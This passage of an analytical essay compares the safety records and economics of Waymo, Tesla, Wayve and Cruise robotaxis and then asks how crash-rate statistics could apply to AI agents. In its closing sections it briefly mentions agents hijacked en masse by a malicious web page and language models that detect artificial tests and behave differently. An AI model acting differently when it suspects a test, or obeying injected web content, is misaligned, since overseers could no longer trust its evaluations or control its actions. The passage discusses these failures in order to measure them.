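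So Tesla's rapid growth in the autumn is consistent with both sides' views. Tesla predicts rapid early growth, and Waymo doesn't deny that a company can put a lot of cars on the road. Their predictions differ on the accident rate at large scale, where there is the least published evidence.

Waymo's total has meanwhile reached 270 million driverless miles, according to CleanTechnica. In early December 2026 the three companies compared as follows.

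| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 270 million | More than 10 million, if all the "autonomous" miles were driverless | None in its London service |
| Public service | 13 to 15 areas, depending on who counts; no freeways since November | Mostly in Texas and Florida; 689 square miles around Austin | London except airports, with a driver |
| Vehicles | 4,488 in the November recalls | About 1,300 | Up to 15 |
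| Company's safety evidence | Crash rates set against those of human drivers | "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles | Improvement ratios from supervised tests |

The last row can't support a ranking, because each company is measuring something different. Tesla's entry comes from its July earnings call, as reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). Even if we accept Tesla's judgment of which incidents are notable, 380,000 miles is too few to tell us much about the incident rate. When a fleet has had no incidents in *n* miles, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, which here is one incident every 127,000 miles. Waymo's freeway incursions in the autumn came to at most about one per million miles. A fleet with the same fault would have had at least a two-in-three chance of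 driving 380,000 miles without an incursion.

Ten million miles is a much better test, because a fault that occurs once per million miles should have turned up about ten times by now. Tesla therefore probably has the evidence to find problems like Waymo's, provided its cars drive on similar roads. Whether outsiders can use that evidence depends on how much Tesla publishes.

### What else differs between the companies

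Even good crash figures wouldn't isolate the effect of end-to-end learning, because Tesla and Waymo differ in too many other ways, most obviously in their sensors. If Tesla's taxis hit things in fog, the cause might be the network or the lack of radar and lidar. Wayve could help separate the two, since it combines end-to-end learning with several kinds of sensor, but it has no driverless service to compare.

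The companies' different starting dates also complicate the comparison. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and had years to find faults before Tesla's taxis existed. Tesla started its service with far better AI methods, and after Waymo had shown the public and regulators that driverless taxis were possible. Kothari points out that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles, which makes Tesla look extraordinarily fast. But most of those Waymo miles must have been supervised, since Brooks knew of no public-road trial without a person in the car as late as May 2019. They are better compared with Tesla's years of supervised FSD than with the 10 million miles it announced in December.

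Wayve announced $1.5 billion in funding in February 2026, some of it conditional on later milestones. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter alone, according to 苏, although that also covers its robots and ordinary cars. If Wayve takes longer to remove its drivers, a smaller budget could explain the delay as easily as a worse method.

Appetite for risk may affect a company's driverless mileage more than anything else. Driverless miles start when a company decides to take the person out of the car, and two companies with equally good software could make that decision a year apart. Most of Tesla's taxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states, so its mileage reflects the risk Tesla and those states were prepared to accept as well as what the cars can do. Waymo's freeway miles likewise stopped in November because a regulator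 and the company lost confidence, though its fleet stayed the same size.

### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

Waymo made its case in August 2026, and Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, elaborated in an interview with Axios. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Even the best large models sometimes hallucinate, and once a car has acted on a model's output, it is too late to request another. Waymo therefore insists on a separate validation layer.

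An independent check can catch individual mistakes, and it is also useful when the network is retrained. In a single network, training that improves one behaviour can disturb another, because both depend on the same internal numbers. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* describes Tesla's updates as often going two steps forward and one step back. The check stays the same when the network changes, so it can at least prevent a new version from breaking a rule that the old one followed.

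However, a layer that checks for collisions and traffic violations can only enforce what it can detect. Waymo's taxis had this layer, along with maps, lidar and radar, when they drove into closed freeway lanes. The layer won't help much if the system has no information that a lane is closed.

Waymo also argues against the route that Tesla took, which is to improve a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone. It calls this a "false summit" and says that a system matures only when it has sole responsibility for the driving. The reasoning is that human supervisors remove evidence that engineers need. If a driver grabs the wheel 50 metres before a row of cones, the recording shows that the driver was worried but not whether the car would have stopped. With millions of such drivers, Tesla has a great deal of data on when people take over and much less on what its cars would have done next.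 Simulation can estimate that, but only as well as the simulator predicts the car and the traffic.

Waymo's own failures support this part of its case, since its cars still entered freeway roadworks after years of testing, and driverless service exposed the problem. But the argument doesn't show that supervised driving is a bad way to begin. Waymo relied heavily on human driving data in its early years. And if "false summit" means that a company can't get from driver assistance to driverless taxis at all, Tesla has already refuted it. When Electrek covered the dispute in August, it could fairly say that Waymo drove Tesla's whole 380,000-mile total in a day, but Tesla now claims more than 25 times that total. Waymo's claim still stands only as one about safety over hundreds of millions of miles, a total Tesla has yet to reach.

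Axios observes that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt would favour the company with the longest record and the most driverless miles. Waymo's rivals have commercial interests too. Wayve plans to license its software to carmakers, whose customers drive everywhere, so it needs a system that works without local maps. Kendall says autonomy "will not scale through city-by-city robotaxi deployments alone". In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he argues that varied training data lets Wayve adapt to new places in weeks instead of years. Tesla's supporters similarly argue that Waymo's lead will matter little once Tesla's software generalises. Electrek saw no clear evidence of that in August. Tesla's growth since then is some evidence, but most of it has come from adding cars in a few friendly states, which is different from driving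 well in many unfamiliar ones.

### How the two approaches have converged

Waymo has also partly moved away from the old method. It now relies on a few large models and can train them together, much as an end-to-end developer would. Both Wayve and Waymo distil a large model into a smaller one for the car and use generated scenes for testing. Tesla promised a car for any road, but it rolled out its taxi service roughly as Waymo did. It opened in one part of one city, kept monitors in the cars for months and then widened the boundary in stages.

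The remaining technical disagreement is over whether the network should also produce explicit objects and lanes for a separate program to check, whether the car needs lidar and radar, and how much a map adds. Each company has made all of these choices at once, so we couldn't tell from a difference in crash rates between Waymo and Tesla which choice mattered. Experiments within one company would be more informative. Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had trained models with some of the sensors removed and found that their perception was far worse. Published failure rates for each combination of sensors, with the same network and the same roads, would do more to settle the sensor question than another 100 million miles from two different fleets.

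Who wins matters even less to the argument over narrow AI, because all three systems only drive. Tesla and Wayve can test whether varied training lets a narrow system work outside narrow conditions. So far, Wayve has driven in different countries with a person at the wheel, and Tesla has removed the person but only within a limited area. Nobody has yet removed both the person and the limit on where the car can drive.

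## Cruise and the cost of handling rare situations

In 2022, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. Two and a half years later, GM gave up on the business after investing more than $10 billion in it, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM reported Cruise's results separately, so they show unusually clearly what it costs to prepare a narrow system for rare situations.

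### What GM's money bought

GM bought Cruise in 2016 for at least $1 billion, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle*. The first paid driverless ride came in June 2022. Cruise (2022) told California's regulator that by that November it was offering free night-time rides across nearly all of San Francisco to staff and selected members of the public. Departing executives quoted by The Robot Report said the company gave 10,000 rides a week at its peak and more than 250,000 driverless rides in all.

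*Robotaxi Economics* (DSHR's Blog, 2023), which draws on New York Times reporting, puts Cruise's fleet at 400 cars and the average San Francisco fare at $10.50. At that fare, 10,000 rides a week would bring in about $105,000, while GM was spending about $45 million a week on Cruise.

Cruise's adjusted losses were $1.9 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024, according to General Motors' *Form 10-K*. Cruise also recorded $1.1 billion in charges in 2024, more than half of it for shelving the Origin, a purpose-built taxi. The total spent on Cruise was more than GM's $10 billion, because Honda, SoftBank and Microsoft had also invested.

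Andrej Karpathy's rule of thumb helps explain why the spending went on so long after the cars could drive. He reckons that each tenfold cut in failures takes about the same amount of work. If so, getting a car to succeed 90% of the time takes only about a sixth of the work needed to reach 99.9999%.

### The collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at 7 miles an hour, but she survived.

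The engineering firm Exponent later found that the software had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. But it had classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi moved out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but here it caused further harm because the software's categories didn't cover this combination of events. Remote staff didn't prevent the harm, and investigators could not establish exactly what the staff had seen that evening, according to Fortune (2024).

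Cruise then told a state regulator that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention the dragging. It showed officials a video of the crash without pointing out that the car had moved again, and they probably didn't see all of it because of connection problems. California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's driverless permit later that month. Cruise halted its service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to The Alpena News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024).

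Cruise paid $2.1 million in fines across three settlements, as much as GM had been spending on the company every eight hours. In one settlement, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to a federal agency.

It is hard to say how much of the damage to Cruise was due to rare situations. The collision was one, and the software handled it badly, but people at Cruise chose to hide the details, and the company might have kept its permit if it had disclosed everything. There were other warnings, though. In August 2023, one Cruise car had hit a fire engine and another had got stuck in wet concrete. Internal documents reported by the journalist Sam Biddle also described the cars' difficulty detecting large holes and, in some situations, children.

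### Why GM stopped

GM ended funding for Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the decision to the time and money needed to expand the business and to growing competition. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by moving Cruise's engineers to driver assistance for private cars. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that "a robotaxi business is not GM's core business".

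GM didn't blame the technology, though a company leaving a market has reasons not to. Cruise had never restarted its driverless service after the collision, so GM would have had to spend a lot more money just to get back to where it had been in 2023, and Waymo would have been further ahead by the time it did. That could be a good reason to quit even if GM was sure the cars would eventually work.

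### What Waymo and others have raised

Waymo's owners, by contrast, kept funding it. The company raised $5.6 billion in 2024, according to Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026). Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a further $16 billion investment in February 2026, which valued the company at $126 billion.

Alphabet supplied $13 billion of Waymo's 2026 funding round, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2026), so outsiders paid $3 billion for about 2.4% of the company. This is evidence against an argument some pessimists made in 2025, that if Alphabet thought self-driving was solved, it would keep Waymo's future profits instead of selling shares to outsiders.

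Waymo's losses are harder to determine than Cruise's because Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of other businesses in a segment called Other Bets. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the segment also includes the health company Verily, the internet provider GFiber and several other businesses.

A total for the whole industry would be even rougher. GM's $10 billion, Waymo's last two rounds and the $1.5 billion Wayve announced add up to about $33 billion. That sum mixes money already spent with money raised for future use, and it leaves out Waymo's earlier funding and everything spent by Tesla, the Chinese companies and the many firms that gave up.

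### What remote helpers do

Cruise had one remote helper for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles in 2023, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The helpers advised on routes and did not steer. Cruise said that a car had a remote session every four to five miles and received help 2–4% of the time, Gizmodo reports. The two reports are consistent, since a helper with 15 to 20 such cars would be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift.

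Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, but most of them must have been doing something other than remote assistance, presumably including cleaning and charging. It takes just over four full-time workers to keep one remote helper on duty around the clock, so one helper for every 15 to 20 cars means at most about 0.3 workers per car. DSHR's Blog drew a harsher conclusion, that the remote staff would be more expensive than the drivers they replaced, because it took most of the operations workers' interventions to be remote rescues.

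Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. Human Progress, an advocacy site, treats this as hard evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It notes that Chinese regulators long required about one helper for every three vehicles.

The improvement over Cruise may be smaller than it looks, because Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include parked and charging cars. The fleet was driving about four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars were on the road at any moment, or 23 per helper. If Cruise counted only cars in service, the two companies' ratios were fairly close.

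We also can't infer from the staffing how often the cars request help. Waymo's fleet drove about 340 miles for each hour that a helper worked. If each request took 30 seconds to answer, the helpers could have handled one about every three miles. Waymo says that its cars resolve most requests before anyone replies and that requests per mile have fallen, but neither Waymo nor its competitors have published their rates. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose theirs.

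The companies do describe what helpers may do. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that helpers at the self-driving truck company Aurora can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the road. Waymo's letter to Markey, published with Aurora's, describes tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car remains in control and can reject the suggestion. A specialist Waymo team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. It can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had done this only in training. Tesla gives its helpers more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

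Cars can reject bad advice, but this safeguard is imperfect. Federal investigators found that a Waymo taxi illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a helper gave the taxi incorrect information.

### What a mile costs

A simple model has three kinds of cost: the fixed cost *F* of developing a system that drives safely, the cost *K* of opening each of *n* cities, and the running cost *c* per mile, which includes the vehicle, cleaning and remote assistance. Over *M* miles, the average cost per mile is (*F* + *nK*)/*M* + *c*. Driving more miles spreads the fixed cost more thinly, but the extra miles only improve profit if each one brings in more than *c*.

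By Waymo's figures for February 2026, its 3,000 cars drove four million miles a week, which is roughly 208 million miles a year, or about 190 miles a day per car. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year that month.

| Item | Dollars per mile | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.53 | $150,000 a car, repaid over five years at 7% interest |
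| Remote assistance | 0.15 | 70 helpers at an assumed $50 an hour |
| Energy, repairs, insurance and cleaning | 0.80 | $12 an hour at an assumed 15 miles an hour |
| Running cost | 1.48 | Sum of the above |
| Revenue | 1.71 | $355 million over 208 million miles |

The vehicle price is the low end of the 2023 estimates in DSHR's Blog. The $12 an hour is the blog's estimate of an Uber driver's expenses. That estimate includes some depreciation, so the table counts that depreciation twice, but it leaves out wages for depot staff.

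On these assumptions, Waymo earns 23 cents a mile before fixed costs, or about $48 million a year. A $200,000 car would reduce that margin to about 5 cents a mile. If Waymo needed as many workers per car as Cruise did, and paid them the blog's wage of $18 an hour for an eight-hour day, staff alone would cost $1.13 a mile and every trip would lose money.

Remote assistance matters much less, because even with one helper for every 15 moving cars, it would cost only about 22 cents a mile. This supports the argument in Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that frequent remote help doesn't ruin the business.

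The fixed cost is much larger. If *F* is $10 billion, roughly what GM invested without reaching a lasting service, Waymo would need about 43 billion miles to recover it at 23 cents a mile. That would take about 200 years at the February 2026 rate, or about ten years with a fleet 20 times as large. DSHR's Blog made a similar point about Cruise, dividing all of GM's spending by 400 cars and finding that each car would have to complete about one ride a minute. But that calculation charges the whole cost of development to a small early fleet, so it is weak evidence about whether a larger fleet could recover the cost.

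### Whether the next city is cheaper

A pessimist can conclude from this that narrow autonomy is profitable only in very large, fairly uniform markets. Driving is one, since Americans alone drive more than three trillion miles a year. Most occupations are far smaller. Suppose 10,000 people each earn $100,000 a year doing a job. If automating it yields the same margin on revenue as in the table, recovering a $10 billion fixed cost would take more than 70 years. The pessimists of 2025 doubted that the investment would pay off even in driving. They pointed out that Waymo had arranged in 2018 to buy up to 82,000 vehicles but was running only about 2,000 seven years later.

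An optimist would reply that the fixed cost paid for something reusable. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months. Places without rules for driverless taxis take much longer, which suggests that the delay there is legal rather than technical. According to Sacra, Waymo served six cities in February 2026 and 14 by early November, so it added more in nine months than in all the years before. Waymo couldn't have done this with $16 billion if *K* were still comparable to *F*.

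Waymo could open cities faster and still not recover the cost of each one. The margin in the table is about $8 million a year for each of the six cities, so a city that cost $40 million to open would take five years to repay that. Newer cities may also bring in less. Waymo gave about 67,000 rides a week per city in February, but if Sacra's November figure of "more than 500,000" is close to the true weekly total, the average had fallen to about 36,000. New services start small, so the average could soon rise.

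The fixed cost also keeps growing after the launch. Waymo updated its software because cars were driving improperly near stopped school buses, but Mawakana said that this wasn't a total fix, since each situation involving a bus is different. Waymo must keep paying for such updates as long as its cars meet new situations. But each update reaches every car, so the cost per mile should fall as the fleet grows, unless expanding to new cities adds problems as fast as it adds miles.

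## Waymo's crash record and the measurement of safety

Every update Waymo installs could make its cars safer or more dangerous. The most direct way to check is to count crashes and divide by the miles driven. Waymo has driven enough miles to measure its injury rate well this way, but not yet its death rate. The developers of most other AI systems have nothing comparable to count.

### How many miles it takes

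Suppose that a car has the same small chance *r* of a fatal failure in every mile, and that one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly *e*^(−*rn*). If that chance is only 5%, a clean record would be a remarkable fluke for such a dangerous car, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*. Solving *e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*. (The same rule limits what Tesla's 380,000 clean miles can show.)

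In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more miles. It requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval, and at the human rate that many deaths take 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human one, 5 billion miles give an even chance of showing that it is lower, and 11 billion give an 80% chance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is below the human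 one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, less than a week's driving from 275 million. But the formula assumes no deaths, and Waymo's taxis had by then been in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, an SUV hit a line of vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another driver then struck the rider and fled, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). A third death came after the June count,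 when a car in Dallas knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

These crashes should count even though the Waymo started none of them. The human death rate includes people who did nothing wrong, such as drivers waiting at red lights, so leaving out blameless crashes on one side only would bias the comparison. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one fatal crash, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. These are the averages at which a Poisson distribution gives a 5% chance of seeing that many events or fewer. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to rule out a rate of 1.09.

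That benchmark counts deaths, but a fleet's record counts vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that human drivers in Waymo's cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would have been in about six fatal crashes. With an expected count of six, chance would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. If there was a third fatal crash before July, the figure rises to 15%. So the record suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but doesn't establish it. Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles.

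### What Waymo counts

Waymo instead relies on more common outcomes. It takes data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated vehicles, and compares them with police records of human crashes in the same counties. The human figures cover only passenger vehicles on the types of road where the taxis operate, excluding freeways. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It counts the worst injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of fault.

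The table gives the number of crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. The numbers in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Their intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
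| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Crash worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 203 | 64 | 68% (60–75%) |

The results have changed little as the mileage has grown. Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% reduction in injury crashes (recounted in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). A second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest figures, Waymo's taxis had 15 intersection collisions with injuries, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

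The gain is smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. These collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the taxi is probably the car in front in most of them. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, a Waymo was struck 13 times and did the striking twice. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers were, although the uncertainty interval only just includes no difference. That counts against the suspicion some people have that robotaxis cause such crashes by braking oddly. Better software may not reduce these crashes much further, since it controls only one of the two vehicles.

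### How much the comparison depends on its assumptions

Waymo's employees wrote or co-wrote most of these studies. The company publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the analysis, and journals have reviewed the methods. Still, Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) treated the question as open. The study by Teoh and colleagues, published that July, came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which has no stake in Waymo's success. IIHS staff read the narratives of hundreds of crashes and decided which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their method is subjective, but it is independent of Waymo's, and the results were broadly similar.

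The institute's study isn't fully independent, because the institute had to use Waymo's mileage figures and the companies write the crash narratives themselves. Jang found that many narratives omit facts that the same company entered elsewhere on the form. No other company publishes enough mileage for this kind of study, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for Tesla or for Cruise when it was operating.

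How safe Waymo looks depends on the choice of human benchmark, especially in San Francisco. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts the police figure for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The same adjustment would raise Teoh and colleagues' figure to 1.87. It brings the two benchmarks within about 2% of each other in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still more than three times as high. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets where its taxis work. Waymo's choice is the better match in principle, but more than half of the 1,024 human crashes in the table come from the San Francisco benchmark, so any error in it would greatly affect the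 total.

Empty taxis also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty taxi. In Jang's study of driverless crashes from several companies, someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes with people in the automated car and 14% of those without. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between automated and human crashes in the share that injured someone. If every driverless car had been occupied and the 44% rate had applied to all the crashes, there would have been about 1.56 times as many injury crashes.

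Applying each of these doubts to Waymo's injury figures gives a rough idea of how much they matter.

| Assumption | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported human crashes | 696 | 183 | 74% |
| The institute's rate for San Francisco, with Waymo's allowance | 625 | 183 | 71% |
| Every taxi occupied | 1,024 | 285 | 72% |
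| All three changes | 425 | 285 | 33% |

The last row is harsher than the evidence warrants, because people leave many injury crashes unreported. Waymo also has a good reply to the objection about empty cars. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes show the same 82% reduction. So the claim that Waymo's taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets looks solid. The size of the advantage is less certain, and I would not rely on the second digit of 82%.

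Time of day probably matters less. Waymo can't adjust for it because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If that's because the taxis do more of their driving at night, the missing adjustment makes Waymo look worse in the comparison with human drivers.

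Another objection is that the software keeps changing during the count, so the average describes a mixture of versions, most of which are no longer in use. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and about 82% of the total does date from after 2024. It also points out that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other safety systems, such as automatic braking. Pooling is fair for judging the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show that the latest update is safe. At four million miles a week, an update that doubled the injury rate would lead to about 23 injury crashes a month instead of 12, and Waymo would probably notice. But Waymo could take years to notice an update that doubled the rate of serious crashes from three per 271 million miles.

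The average human driver is also a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe". A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo included a somewhat tougher comparison, with drivers of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers of all cars.

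We can't infer much from these figures about places or roads that the data don't cover. The comparison is for city streets, and even if it included freeways, a crash count would miss a taxi that drives into a closed freeway lane without hitting anyone. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the result as "on a limited scale" and argues that the federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion.

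### Why the method is hard to apply to an agent

Consider an agent that runs the office of a small firm, with access to its email, bank account and website. Its developers might like to publish a table like Waymo's, but they would struggle to choose a denominator. A mile is the same length for everyone, while an agent's "task" could be a two-line reply or a week spent moving the firm's records to a new system. Counting actions or hours gives a definite number, but an hour of drafting letters carries much less risk than an hour of making payments. (An agent's time horizon doesn't help, because the length of a task says little about how much harm a mistake in it would do.)

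The mix of situations also has to stay fairly stable. A street in Phoenix will look much the same next month, and Waymo can reweight the human data by location when its mix changes. Even so, Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new cities. An AI agent's success, however, changes the work it is given. People who find that it handles invoices well will soon ask it to negotiate with suppliers, and its record on invoices is little evidence of how well it will negotiate.

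Road-safety researchers already agree on most of the harms to count. They can record whether an airbag deployed, and American police grade injuries on a standard scale. An AI agent's errors are harder to compare, since it might leak a customer's address, give bad advice or delete a file that nobody needs until the following year. Money lost and hours of downtime are easy enough to add up, but nobody has agreed on how to combine them with a breach of privacy. Many errors would also never come to light. Some crashes go unreported too, but researchers can at least estimate how many.

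Measuring safety this way also requires a human baseline. The institute could draw on 222 billion miles of human driving because police forces and highway agencies have collected crash and mileage figures for decades. Few employers record how often an office manager pays the wrong supplier. Developers could hire people to do a sample of the same tasks, and for common work that would be worth the expense. It would not help with work that no person does, such as answering thousands of customers at once.

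The formula at the start of this section also assumes that failures are independent. This is roughly true of Waymo's crashes, partly because many of them begin with someone else's mistake. Teoh and colleagues judged that the taxi was clearly not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they used. Agents that share a model could fail together on a much larger scale, for instance if thousands of copies read the same malicious web page. When failures come in batches of *m*, a developer needs *m* times as many clean trials to rule out a given rate. Ruling out a rate of one failure per million tasks takes about three million clean tasks if failures are independent, but about three billion if they come in batches of a thousand.

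Finally, the system has to behave the same way in testing as in ordinary use. Waymo meets this condition because its figures come from its ordinary service. Vehicles can also violate it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during laboratory tests. An AI agent's behaviour can differ without anyone intending it to. A language model may detect clues that a task is artificial, and tests that never give an agent access to a bank account can't show whether it would misuse one. In such cases, even a million trials without a failure are weak evidence about real use, because the chance of failure in the trials was different.

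An agent can meet some of the conditions. A firm could let it issue refunds up to a fixed amount, then have accountants check a random sample and count the money lost. The agent's record would be much easier to interpret, but only because the firm had made open-ended work more like driving.

### Error rates on one fixed task

The same arithmetic works well for bounded AI with a fixed job, such as sorting claims for burst pipes. If an insurer's staff check 3,000 claims at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If the true rate is about 1%, checking 9,600 claims will measure it to within 20% of its value. Samples of this size are manageable because the errors are common enough to count and minor enough to tolerate during the count.

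Jang's study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, only to read 2,653 crash narratives and fill in a fixed form. Jang then checked the answers against boxes that the companies had filled in separately and that the model was not given. The model correctly identified whether a crash happened on a public road 99.6% of the time, but it identified the type of crash correctly only 74.4% of the time.

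The model correctly judged whether the automated car had struck the other vehicle or been struck 86.7% of the time, but this average hid a bias in the cases that matter most for blame. Of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model identified only seven. Jang attributes this to the companies' wording, which the model tended to follow even when instructed to use only the geometry of the impact. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main analysis.

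Jang also made small edits to 50 narratives to test whether the model's judgement of what people would report to the police changed when it should. Adding an injury or another trigger raised the rating in at least 94% of cases. But edits that should have made no difference, such as changing the company's name, altered the rating about 18% of the time. Researchers can use this kind of test without knowing the correct ratings for the original narratives, as long as they are confident about how each edit should affect the rating.

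Logged error rates can therefore establish how well a system does one job on material like the sample, if someone can reliably check its answers. For one type of crash, a turn across the path of an oncoming car, the boxes on the form couldn't supply the right answer, so Jang could only set bounds on the effect of the model's errors. The rates also stop applying when the material changes, so an insurer that measured its system in a mild summer would have to measure it again after the first hard frost.

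### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

With a language model, unlike a car, a developer can calculate the probability of a particular output without waiting for it to appear, because the model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that a small test would probably miss.

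Jones and colleagues estimated, for each query in a set, the probability *p* that the model would respond with unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. Most of these probabilities are minute, but when a model has many users, the queries with the highest probabilities matter most. They found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query, the one with the highest *p*, by roughly the same fraction. A line fitted to the worst queries in a small sample can therefore predict the worst query in a much larger one.

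As an invented example, suppose that −ln *p* for the worst query is 20 in a sample of 100 and 14 in a sample of 1,000. The fraction is then 0.7. After three more tenfold increases, to a million queries, −ln *p* should fall to about 4.8, which makes *p* about 0.8%. A behaviour with less than a one-in-a-million chance on the worst of 1,000 queries would have nearly a one-in-a-hundred chance on the worst of a million. No driving company can do this with crashes, because its software can't give the exact probability of a collision that didn't happen.

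The forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude, so tests on thousands of queries could help developers estimate how often a behaviour will appear in millions, without waiting for failures. But developers have to name the behaviour beforehand, and the test queries have to resemble the ones that users will send. The method therefore can't reveal a hazard that nobody thought to look for, or predict what happens when users start giving the model new tools. It is also easier to apply to a single response than to an agent's week of work, in which many harmless steps can add up to a harmful result.

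### Safety cases

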